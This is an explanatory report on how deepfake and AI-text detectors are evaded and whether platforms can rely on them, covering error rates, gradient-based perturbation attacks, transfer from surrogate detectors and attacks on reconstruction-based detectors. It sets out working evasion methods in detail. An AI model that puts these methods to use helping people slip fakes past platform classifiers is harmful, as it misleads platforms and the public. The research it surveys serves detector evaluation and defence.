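# Evasion of deepfake detectors and whether platforms can rely on AI-content classifiers

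## What is an AI-content classifier, and what counts as evading it?

An AI-content classifier, or detector, is a machine-learning model that takes an image, a recording or a piece of text and returns a score for how likely it is that AI produced it. It uses only the item itself. A provenance mark, by contrast, is a watermark or signed metadata that a generator attaches when it makes the item, for software to read later. Marks help only if the generator's maker added them and nobody has since removed them, so people turn to detectors when a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that passes for real) has no mark.

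By 2020, some detectors did well even on images from generators that were not in their training data. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, then got one of those detectors to score fake images as real by making small, computed changes to them. Researchers have since attacked newer image detectors, text detectors and commercial services, and some of them conclude that such tools are not ready for wide use. They may be right, but that conclusion requires several inferences beyond the experiments, and each needs its own evidence.

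### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Write the detector as a function f that turns an item x into a number between 0 and 1. Whoever runs it picks a threshold τ and flags the item when f(x) ≥ τ. Most current image detectors fit this form whatever their architecture, as Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a benchmark of images altered to fool detectors, point out. Two rates then describe how the detector behaves:

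- true positive rate = the probability that f(x) ≥ τ when x is AI-made
- false positive rate = the probability that f(x) ≥ τ when x is human-made

Moving the threshold τ changes which items the classifier flags, but not their scores. Here are invented scores for ten AI images and ten photographs, with the two rates that result from setting τ at the bottom of each band.

| Threshold | AI images in the band | Photographs in the band | True positive rate | False positive rate |
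|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.97, 0.95 | none | 20% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.59, 0.52 | 0.93 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33, 0.28 | 100% | 40% |
| 0 | none | 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 100% | 100% |

Papers usually summarize all of this with one number, the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the area under the curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as τ decreases. It also equals the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random human-made one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. The table gives 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs, and the AI image scores higher in 90 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. Eight of the other ten pairs involve the same photograph, which scored 0.93. To avoid wrongly flagging that photograph, the threshold has to be above 0.93, where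 the detector catches two of the ten fakes.

The AUC averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. A platform that acts on flags, and whose users mostly post their own photographs and writing, can tolerate only a very low false positive rate, perhaps below 1%. Because that range is only a hundredth of the full range, a detector could catch nothing within it and still have an AUC of 0.99.

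Real detectors show a milder version of this. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four language models rewrite 1,800 human texts and write new ones on the same topics, then ran five text detectors. On the new texts, FastDetectGPT had an AUC of 0.990 and caught 91.2% at a 1% false positive rate. On the rewritten human texts, its AUC was still 0.874, but it caught only 30.8% at the same false positive rate. It is debatable whether human text polished by a model should count as AI text. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports on a detector with an AUC of 0.89 that caught under 20%, also at a 1% false positive rate.

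For images, the best current evidence comes from Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images from 42 generators. They trained existing detectors on part of it and tested them at the usual threshold of 0.5, which gave very different error rates from one detector to the next. One detector, DMID, had an AUC of about 0.92 on one generator's images and caught 35% of them, while flagging fewer than 1% of real images. Another, LASTED, had an AUC of 0.81 on the hardest images but caught only 12%, because it scored nearly all images, real or generated, below 0.5. A third, EFFORT, flagged more than half of all real images.

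Lowering LASTED's threshold would fix part of this problem by catching more, but it would also produce more false positives. Choosing a threshold also takes labelled examples that resemble what the detector will meet, and even those can mislead. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a study of AI-written peer reviews, a threshold calibrated for a false positive rate of 0.1% gave the detector Binoculars an actual rate of 0.8% on reviews from the same conference. For GLTR, an older method, a threshold meant to give 1% gave 10.6% on reviews from a different conference. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 commercial, open-source and general-purpose models and found that some ranked images well but classified them badly at the thresholds they shipped with. Its test set had only 21 real images, so one wrong flag moves the false positive rate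 by almost five percentage points, and the result is best read as support for the larger studies.

### What the scores respond to

Image detectors use roughly two kinds of evidence, the older of which is pixel-level traces. Generators build a picture by enlarging a coarse internal version of it, which leaves regular patterns. These appear as peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, mostly at the high frequencies that represent fine detail. A network trained on enough real and fake images learns to detect them. The patterns are reliable evidence in a file straight from the generator, but they are easily lost afterwards because resizing and compression discard fine detail first.

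The newer kind of detector starts from a large vision model trained for another purpose, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The builder leaves that model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on the features it produces. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, built one on DINOv3, another such model, using fakes from a single generator. It averaged an AUC of nearly 0.99 across ten generators, nine of them new to the detector, and moderate compression and resizing barely reduced its performance.

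To find out why, they ran a diffusion model partly backwards to turn real photographs into noise, then forwards to regenerate them. The copies showed the same scenes as the originals, but their scores moved closer to "fake" the further back the model had been run. By swapping frequency bands between originals and copies, they traced the difference to low and middle frequencies, which compression mostly preserves. This finding is the best reason in the recent literature to doubt that detectors must be fragile. It does not refute the REALIS results, because Gushchin and colleagues tested other detectors, on images they had chosen for difficulty.

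Text detectors work from word choice. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word based on the words before it, and AI text tends to use the more probable words. GLTR looks at how high each word ranks in the model's predictions. FastDetectGPT compares the probability of the actual text with that of alternatives the model might have written, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. Other detectors are neural networks trained on labelled human and AI text, with no explicit rule about probabilities. Perrone and Romano also describe newer detectors that have a language model rewrite the text and then count the edits, since models tend to change AI text less than human text.

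### Four ways to get past a detector

The deliberate, technical way to evade a detector is to add an adversarial perturbation, a change δ to the image x that brings the detector's score f(x + δ) below the threshold τ without changing any pixel by more than a budget ε. A typical budget is 8/255, where 255 is the full range of a colour channel. How hard δ is to find depends on the attacker's access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can compute which way to push each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and must either learn from the target detector's outputs or compute δ against a stand-in detector, called a surrogate, and hope that δ transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Platforms do not usually publish their detectors, so most uploaders realistically have only black-box access.

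People crop, resize and screenshot pictures, and platforms recompress them, without trying to evade detection. When Gushchin and colleagues put their hard images through random chains of such changes, the average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.60. The chains were harsher than a single upload, with up to five changes each, often followed by further shrinking, and a few of the changes were adversarial. The result is therefore a stress test rather than an estimate of how one platform's processing affects detection. The field now treats detection on altered images as a separate problem from detection on clean files. In the *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) ranked competition entries primarily by AUC on distorted images and secondarily by AUC on clean ones.

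Detectors also miss content because of distribution shift, a difference between the data they were trained on and the data they are used on. New generators are the obvious source. In REALIS, the detectors caught 69.3% of generated images in the standard test set and 44.7% in the expert set, which contains images from newer and commercial generators. But novelty alone does not explain the misses, because average AUC on the standard test set was nearly the same for generators the detectors had trained on (0.865) and those they had not (0.853). Some generators are harder to detect than others, and nobody has established why. Detection rates for text also vary by generator. In the peer-review study, Binoculars, at a single threshold, caught 98.9% of the reviews written by a Llama model and 23.4% of those written by a GPT model.

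The easiest way to evade a classifier is to submit a different fake. Carlini and Farid give the example of a fictional congressional candidate, invented by a teenager, whose profile picture came from a website of AI-generated faces. Any plausible face would have worked. If a detector catches a share T of fakes and each attempt is independent, the expected number of uploads until one passes is 1/(1 − T), which is ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. This assumes that the platform allows repeated attempts, which it need not do, and that the forger has substitutes. Substitutes are easier to find for a profile photo than for a specific picture meant to show a real politician at a real event, although the forger can always generate that scene again.

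The word "evasion" suggests intent, but of these, only perturbation is always intentional. Someone may recompress a picture to hide its origin or because the file was too large, and the detector's score drops either way. In this report, evasion means any detector failure that the uploader causes on purpose, by whatever means. Much of the attack literature uses a narrower definition, which requires the change to be nearly invisible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. Pirates who stream a boxing match, for example, crop it or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. An attacker limited to invisible changes has a harder task, so success under that limit suggests that less restricted attacks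 will work too.

Intent also affects how the defender can respond. Gilmer and colleagues argue that any procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a stable population of items, so the defender can collect samples and retrain on them. This applies to compression and to a new generator. But an attacker who computes a perturbation δ against the current detector can compute it again after the detector is updated.

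### From the laboratory to the platform

The inference that the rest of this reference tests runs as follows.

1. Researchers who hold a detector's parameters can alter a fake image so that the detector scores it as real.
2. The alteration also works on a detector whose parameters the attacker does not have.
3. It survives the compression and resizing that platforms apply to uploads.
4. Detectors of AI-written text fail in a comparable way, although nobody can change a word by 8/255.
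5. The systems that platforms run are enough like the research detectors to share their weaknesses.
6. People who post AI content exploit those weaknesses, or get through by easier means.
7. Defenders cannot harden detectors enough to stop them.
8. The errors that remain, at a platform's volume of uploads, are too many for the job the detector has to do.
9. Therefore platforms cannot deploy such classifiers robustly.

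The conclusion depends on some of these steps more than others. If step 3 were false, post-processing and new generators could still support the conclusion. If step 6 were false, the earlier steps would matter for a few determined forgers but hardly at all for most of what people post. Eddoubi and colleagues make most of the argument in one step. From attacks that transfer to unseen detectors, with some tests of commercial services, they conclude that current detectors are not "reliable enough for widespread real-world adoption" without better robustness. They deliberately saved their altered images in a lossless format and left out post-processing, to test a worst case for the defender. They consider a detector that fails on their images not robust, but caution that one that passes may still fail against an attack aimed at it in particular.

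Step 9 also depends on what "robustly" means, which varies with the use. A platform that removes posts or labels them publicly with no human check needs a false positive rate that is tiny on its own users' uploads and stays tiny as those uploads change. A platform that only sorts items for moderators can tolerate many more wrong flags, since each takes a moderator about a minute to check. A platform that wants to know what share of its uploads is AI-made can tolerate individual mistakes if it knows the detector's true and false positive rates. It can then calculate the share as (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate), but the result will be wrong if distribution shift changes those rates. For text, the platform must also decide how much AI involvement it cares about. According to *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), a detector meant to catch any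 AI involvement should above all keep false positives low, whereas AUC is a reasonable target for one meant to catch mostly machine-written text.

Deterrence is the easiest goal for a classifier to meet. Gilmer and colleagues note that imperfect malware classifiers are useful where attackers have little to gain by beating them. Carlini and Farid grant that even a beatable detector would have made the teenager's fictional candidate harder to create. They also warn of a "false sense of security", because a fake gains credibility when it passes. How much that matters depends on what the platform does with a low score. If it displays a "verified real" badge, it endorses every fake the detector misses. If it acts only on high scores and makes no claim about other content, a missed fake has roughly the same credibility as it would with no detector.

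## How can an invisible change make a detector call a fake image real?

An attacker who has a detector's parameters can find a perturbation δ with the same method used to train it. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to move the scores of example images towards the right answers. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead adjusts the image until its score moves towards the wrong answer.

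The usual way to state the attacker's problem fixes the budget in advance:

minimize f(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where i runs over the values in the image file, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The alternative is to look for the smallest change that works, which means minimizing the size of δ subject to f(x + δ) < τ. Gradient-based methods cope badly with that kind of constraint, so Carlini and Farid moved it into the objective:

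minimize ‖δ‖₂ + c · f(x + δ)

‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and c sets how much weight a lower score gets relative to a smaller change. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and the detector still flags it, but if c is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so they searched for a value in between. The fixed-budget version suits benchmarks because it allows the same maximum change against every detector. The smallest-change version is better for measuring how fragile a particular detector is.

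### One step and a projection

The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one number for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Software computes the whole list in one pass, by the same procedure that training uses. An attack step then lowers every value whose gradient is positive by a small amount α, and raises every value whose gradient is negative by the same amount:

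x′ = xₜ − α · sign(∇f(xₜ))

Because the step uses only the sign, every value moves by the full α, even if its own effect on the score is tiny. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this rule as a single step with α = ε. Most of the later studies use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. After every step, PGD also projects the image back into the budget:

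xₜ₊₁ = x′, with each value clipped to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε

Suppose a pixel value started at 0.500 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the steps move it to 0.540, the projection returns it to 0.531. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image.

### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that changes this small should matter to a detector that works well on ordinary images. The simplest explanation uses a detector that is only a weighted sum. Its raw score is w·x + b, and a logistic function turns that into a number between 0 and 1. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker change each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. If every change goes in the direction that lowers the score, the total effect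 is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A fake with a raw score of 3 gets an output of 0.95. The change lowers its raw score to −2.9 and its output to 0.05.

Now let the changes have the same size but random signs. Most of them cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

That leaves the output at 0.95. The aligned change is 388 times as effective as the random one, although both alter every value by the same amount and neither is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an aligned change of ε to each input moves a linear model's score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. An attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger image without changing any single value more.

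So a detector can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack, and experiments on real networks support this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits from images with added random noise as large as the planned attack. The networks still misread 86% or 90% of the attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. Eddoubi and colleagues tested AI-image detectors and found that Gaussian noise within the attack's size limit lowered AUC by 10 to 16% of its value on unaltered images. Computed perturbations lowered it by 65 to 87%, even though they came from attacks on other detectors.

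The linear example only partly explains how attacks work on deep networks. Many networks are linear in pieces. The space of possible images divides into regions, and the network behaves like a weighted sum inside each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually do not, and that the network is less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones. The example still shows how many small effects can add up to a large one, and PGD does not need the network to be linear over the whole distance because it recomputes the gradient as it goes.

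### The 2020 attacks

Carlini and Farid mainly attacked a detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published in the same year. It was a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single generator. The detector was robust for its time. It also worked on images from ten generators it had not seen, and its AUC stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring.

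The smallest-change attack on the detector produced changes so small that saving the image erased them, because an image file rounds every value to the nearest 1/255. Carlini and Farid therefore allowed changes of exactly that size, which amounts to flipping a value's lowest-order bit, and tried to alter as few pixels as possible. After each round, they restored the pixels that had changed least, kept those fixed, and repeated the attack on the rest. In a sample of 10,000 fakes, flipping bits in 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes classified as real. The share rose to 71% with 2% of the pixels, 90% with 4%, and nearly 100% with 11%.

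In the linear example, changing 1% of the values would move the raw score by only 0.06. The real detector must therefore have been far more sensitive to some pixels than to others, or many of the fakes must have scored close to the threshold, or both. The threshold in this experiment gave a false positive rate of 5%, which the two authors call high because fakes are so rare. A platform that wanted a 1% rate would have to set the threshold higher, and a fake would then need even less change to fall below it.

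The second attack used the fixed-budget version, again with changes of at most 1/255. When it could flip the lowest bit of every pixel, the AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.0005, so almost every altered fake scored as more authentic than almost every real photograph. Reversing the detector's scores could in principle catch these altered fakes, because an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, but it would let unaltered fakes pass. An attacker who knew of the reversal could also stop sooner, once the fake's score was in the normal range for photographs.

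Both of these attacks need a separate calculation for each image, which took under a tenth of a second. The other two white-box attacks need only one calculation for all images. In one, Carlini and Farid computed a 24-by-24-pixel square of noise, covering about 1% of the picture, that they could paste onto any fake. It lowered the AUC to 0.085. The square is plainly visible, but the attack shows that a small corner of an image can outweigh the rest in the detector's decision.

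The last attack worked inside the generator. StyleGAN, which generates faces, takes one input for broad attributes such as pose and hair colour and another for fine ones such as freckles. Carlini and Farid computed a single setting of the fine-detail input that lowered the detector's score whatever the broad attributes were. The faces were as photorealistic as before, but the AUC on StyleGAN images fell from 0.99 to 0.17. Because the attacker never alters a finished picture, a limit on pixel changes doesn't apply, and a defence that searches for added noise would find none.

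A second detector, by Joel Frank and colleagues, identifies which generator made an image. It caught 99% of the images from one generator, but none after Carlini and Farid flipped the lowest bit of half the pixels. Their black-box attack on the Wang detector was weaker but still reduced its AUC to 0.22.

They also ran the attack in reverse, to make real photographs score as fake. This was harder, because they had to change just under 7% of the pixels to fool the detector on half of the photographs, compared with 1% for fakes. They found this surprising and did not explain it. The detector may respond to traces that generators leave, which may be easier to disturb than to create. The photographs may also have scored further from the threshold than the fakes did. Changing the lowest-order bits of 7% of the pixels is still invisible, so someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could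 repost an altered copy that the detector would flag.

### Why forensic detectors were so sensitive

The Wang detector was fragile even compared with other neural networks. An overall change ‖δ‖₂ of 0.02 was enough to halve its true positive rate. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each pixel value by about one seventy-fifth of the smallest step a file can store. A network of the same design, trained to recognize objects in images of the same size, needed a change more than 16 times as large to drop to chance. Elsewhere, Carlini and Farid put the general difference at roughly ten times.

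To find out why such small changes work, researchers averaged the perturbations from 2,000 attacked images. The average for the detector was a highly regular pattern that lined up with an 8 × 8 pixel grid, while the average for an object classifier had no such structure. JPEG compression processes images in blocks of that size and leaves faint traces at their edges. The researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that the training data contained a JPEG artefact. If the real images had been JPEG-compressed and the fakes had not, the detector could have learned to treat a faint grid as a sign that an image is real, and an attacker would only have to add that grid to a fake image.

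Later work makes this more plausible. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists the Wang training data among several datasets with this imbalance, in which most of the real images had been JPEGs before they were saved in a lossless format, while the fakes had always been lossless. The paper then uses another dataset, GenImage, to show that such an imbalance can mislead a detector. One detector trained on GenImage correctly classified 80% of uncompressed photographs of faces, 95% of the same photographs after light compression, and 100% after heavy compression. Photographs contain no generator traces for compression to destroy, so the detector must have been treating compression as a sign of authenticity.

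Grommelt and colleagues did not run this test on the Wang detector, whose training had included random JPEG compression that should have made the cue less useful. The suspicion that a JPEG artefact made this detector unusually sensitive therefore remains unconfirmed. The artefact also cannot fully explain the weakness, because removing the imbalance did not make the design robust. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained the Wang design using fakes whose file format and compression matched those of the real images, and a white-box attack at 8/255 still reduced its AUC to 0.00. The artefact may still have made the original detector more sensitive, since 8/255 is eight times the change that Carlini and Farid allowed.

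A more general reason is that people cannot see the differences between a good fake and a photograph, unlike those between a cat and a dog, which involve large changes to many pixels. When the typical difference between two classes is small, a small change can be enough to move an image from one to the other.

### Predictive but fragile features

This fits a wider theory of why neural networks are vulnerable, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) set out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

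E[y · g(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so, on average, after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets only the first condition is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use fragile features whenever they improve it.

In their main experiment, they took photographs of everyday objects, perturbed each one until a classifier assigned it to a wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. They then trained a new classifier on it from scratch, and it did well on normal, correctly labelled test images. Pictures of dogs could not have taught it to recognise cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify cats in ordinary photographs.

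The title overstates the case somewhat, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that vulnerability may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often it does. They attacked one network and checked whether the perturbation also changed the combined output of four others, identical except for their random starting weights. A perturbation that did so had probably altered a feature that all the networks use. Otherwise, they classed it as exploiting a bug, meaning a blind spot of one particular network. When only small changes to the image were allowed, a sizeable share of successful attacks exploited bugs, but with larger changes most exploited features. After small random rotations, crops and colour changes, 86% of the images built to exploit bugs went back to their correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary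 attack images kept the wrong one.

Both of these papers are about object recognition, but the theory of fragile features should apply even more to AI-image detectors. An object classifier could in principle do without fragile patterns, because visible shapes are enough to tell a cat from a dog. If a fake has no visible flaw, a detector can use only invisible evidence. It is harder to say how much of the 2020 result came from fragile features, since its budget of 1/255 is in the range where Crawford and colleagues found many bugs.

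Using coarser patterns instead of fine pixel detail does not make a detector safe. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) compared four detectors built on convolutional networks, the older design, with four built on CLIP. When fine detail was filtered out, the one CLIP-based detector tested this way did best with only the coarser frequencies left, while the one convolutional detector needed more of the fine ones. Perturbations against convolutional detectors were concentrated at medium and high frequencies, and those against CLIP-based detectors at medium and low ones. PGD and two related attacks still succeeded every time against all eight detectors.

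So even a coarse feature can be vulnerable to an invisible change. The DINOv3 detector described earlier relies on low and middle frequencies, which helps it against compression. That doesn't establish that it can resist an attack, because an attacker who can compute the gradient can put the perturbation at whatever frequencies the detector uses.

### Detectors built since then

Newer detector designs are also vulnerable to white-box attack. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors, including convolutional networks, CLIP-based classifiers and a detector that judges patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and all seven failed. At a budget of 16/255, AUC was 0.00 for five of them and 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. At 8/255, no detector's AUC was above 0.03.

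These figures somewhat overstate what a forger could achieve, because the attack pushed fakes towards "real" and also photographs towards "fake", while a forger controls only the fakes. The changes are also not necessarily invisible. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1, the altered images in the benchmark averaged 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, and Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call them imperceptible. But the budget alone does not determine how visible the changes are. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, measured an average SSIM of 0.989 for a related attack on other images, also at 8/255.

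Smaller perturbations also fool recent detectors. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe their entry in a contest to make fake faces that pass detectors. They computed perturbations of at most 2/255 against 12 detectors at once and tested the resulting 1,002 images. The share that passed ranged from 83.4% for the most resistant detector to 100% for four others. Some of those fakes might have passed unaltered, but the paper also reports an earlier attempt that used conventional post-processing. Against one modern detector, which combines two large vision models, 8% of the images passed in that attempt, compared with 97% with the computed perturbation.

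Kim and colleagues also found that the perturbations became less effective when a detection system cropped the image to the face before scoring it. The loss was large for some detectors and smaller for others, and they could not find any perturbations within 2/255 that worked both with and without the crop. White-box access therefore has to include knowledge of whatever the system does to an image before the network receives it.

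The best candidate for an exception is DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without captions or labels. Musso and colleagues put small classifiers on top of three unchanged vision models and ran PGD at 8/255:

| Underlying model | AUC before the attack | AUC after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.88 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Swin | 0.79 | 0.00 | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 62% |

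They suggest that DINOv2's training, which covers both whole images and small patches, makes it respond to the structure of objects and gives it a smoother score, with fewer steep gradients to exploit. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. A weak result for PGD can also mean that the gradients were unhelpful and that a better-designed attack would succeed. The detector that let 97% of Kim's fakes through uses DINOv2 as one of its two models, although its makers had also adjusted the models' weights. An AUC of 0.32 is also still worse than guessing. DINOv2 appears to make the attack harder, but it does not make the detector robust.

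Training a detector on attacked images is the more direct remedy, and a later section takes it up.

### Attacking a detector that has no classifier

Other detectors are not trained on real and fake images, so they have no classifier whose gradient an attacker could follow. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) examined three of these, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. These detectors rely on how generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux produce images. The generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. An encoder E turns images into latents and a decoder D turns latents back into images. Together they form an autoencoder.

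Every picture from such a generator has come out of D. Passing it through E and D once more therefore changes it very little, whereas a photograph loses more in the process. The detector measures the loss,

error(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

and takes a low error as a sign that the image is AI-made. The distance d is usually LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. AEROBLADE uses this error as it stands. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, to isolate the contribution of fine detail. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but has little effect on photographs.

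The attacker therefore tries to make a fake hard to reconstruct. E, D and LPIPS are all differentiable, so the attacker can use gradient steps as before, but now to increase the objective instead of reducing it. Demchenko and colleagues tried two objectives. One maximizes the reconstruction error, LPIPS(x + δ, D(E(x + δ))). The other maximizes ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖₂, the distance between the latents of the original and altered images. If the altered latent is unlike those the decoder normally handles, the decoder will reconstruct the image badly.

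Both attacks generally reduced AUC to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, with changes to the fakes only. Neither attack used any details of the particular detector, and the same altered images were used against all three detectors. Attacking the error directly reduced detection more than the latent version did, but it also distorted the picture more. At 3/255, its LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the latent version, although both had an SSIM of around 0.96. The detection method seems to withstand slightly larger changes than the Wang detector, which collapsed at 1/255, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and attacks.

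The word "inherently" in the title is a little strong, because a second measurement can recover some of the detection performance lost to the attack. The main experiments used only the part of RDD that measures reconstruction error. RDD can also score how well the generator's diffusion model removes noise from the latent. On unaltered Midjourney images this second score was close to useless, but it improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack pushed the latents away from what the diffusion model had learned. Including it noticeably weakened the latent attack but helped much less against the direct one. That result comes from 100 Midjourney images, and the attack wasn't designed to lower the second score at the same time, which an informed attacker would try next. The main experiments were also small, with 300 fakes and 100 photographs.

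The title is right about access. A reconstruction detector works best when it has the autoencoder of the generator that made the image. If that generator is open, the forger has the same autoencoder, so the defender cannot keep this essential component secret. A platform that trains its own classifier can at least withhold the parameters. The attack also carried over between the three autoencoders in the study.

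## Does evasion work when the attacker cannot see the detector?

Most uploaders have only black-box access, meaning they can't see the detector's internals, so they must compute a perturbation on a surrogate model or learn from the target detector's outputs. Both approaches can work, though less reliably than a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see the internals.

Carlini and Farid tested transfer with a surrogate detector they trained themselves. It was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the Wang detector's ResNet-50, and it performed worse, with an AUC of 0.85 and about three times the Wang detector's error rate. Perturbations of at most 1/255 reduced the surrogate's AUC to 0.003. The same perturbed images reduced the Wang detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22.

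The attacker therefore doesn't need a surrogate detector as good as the target. But these two detectors were similar, since both were ResNets trained on images from the same generator, ProGAN. Carlini and Farid assumed an attacker who knows the general type of defence but not its details. Later studies tested surrogates that were less similar to the target.

### Why perturbations transfer

Carlini and Farid argue that detectors trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between real and fake, so a change that moves an image across one detector's boundary often moves it across another's. This fits the theory of fragile features. If a generator leaves a pattern that is predictive but easy to disturb, any detector trained on its images will tend to rely on it.

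The linear example from earlier shows that a surrogate can work even if it only slightly resembles the target. The target has 150,528 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and the fake has a raw score of 3. An attacker who doesn't know the weights follows the signs of a surrogate's weights instead. If the signs agree for a share p of the values, the attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of a white-box attack. With p = 0.5, it has no effect. At a budget of 8/255, a white-box attack would lower the score by about 47. With p = 0.55, the surrogate attack has a tenth of that effect, which is still enough to lower the score from 3 to −1.7. A larger budget can therefore make up for a poor surrogate.

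Detectors also differ in how they process images before scoring them, which makes transfer harder. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2021) attacked four video detectors from the three best entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition. Each detector finds the face in a video frame, crops and resizes it, and scores it with a convolutional network. They computed perturbations for 100 fake and 100 real videos against one detector at a time. The perturbations always fooled that detector, but their success rate against the other three ranged from 12% to 94% and averaged 38%.

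To improve transfer, they looked for a perturbation that would survive differences in cropping and resizing:

minimize the average of f(t(x + δ)) over random transformations t

Here t shifts the image, shrinks and re-enlarges it, or adds noise. For real videos, the attack raises the score instead. Average success against the other detectors rose to 61%, but the changes also grew, from about 2/255 to 3.4/255 on average. Transfer was strongest between the two detectors that used the same network, at 89% in one direction and 99% in the other.

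The choice of surrogate detector mattered as much as the attack method. With the improved attack, perturbations computed on one team's detector fooled each of the others at least 72% of the time, while those computed on another team's detector fooled the others at most 49% of the time. All four detectors were weak even before the attack, with AUCs of about 0.72 on the competition's test set, although the success rates count only videos that a detector had originally classified correctly.

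### Averaging over several surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate resembles the target can use several at once and minimize their average score:

minimize (1/M) · Σ fₘ(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where f₁ to f_M are the surrogates. In the linear example, this amounts to letting the surrogates vote on the direction in which to change each value. If seven surrogates each agree with the target on 55% of the values, and their errors are independent, the majority agrees with it on 61%. The attack then has 22% of the white-box effect instead of 10%. Surrogates of the same design tend to make the same errors, so a varied set helps more than a large one.

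Eddoubi and colleagues built RAID on this principle. They started with 24,000 images (4,800 photographs and 19,200 fakes from four text-to-image generators). They perturbed each one to fool seven detectors at once, using three attack algorithms at three budgets each, which produced 216,000 altered images. Anyone can test a new detector on these images without computing an attack.

Before that, they measured how well perturbations transfer from a single surrogate. The table gives AUCs at 16/255 for four of the seven detectors: Wang and Corvi, which use ResNet-50, and Ojha and Koutlis, which use CLIP.

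| Perturbation computed on | Wang | Corvi | Ojha | Koutlis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Wang | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Corvi | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Ojha | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Koutlis | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| All six other detectors | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

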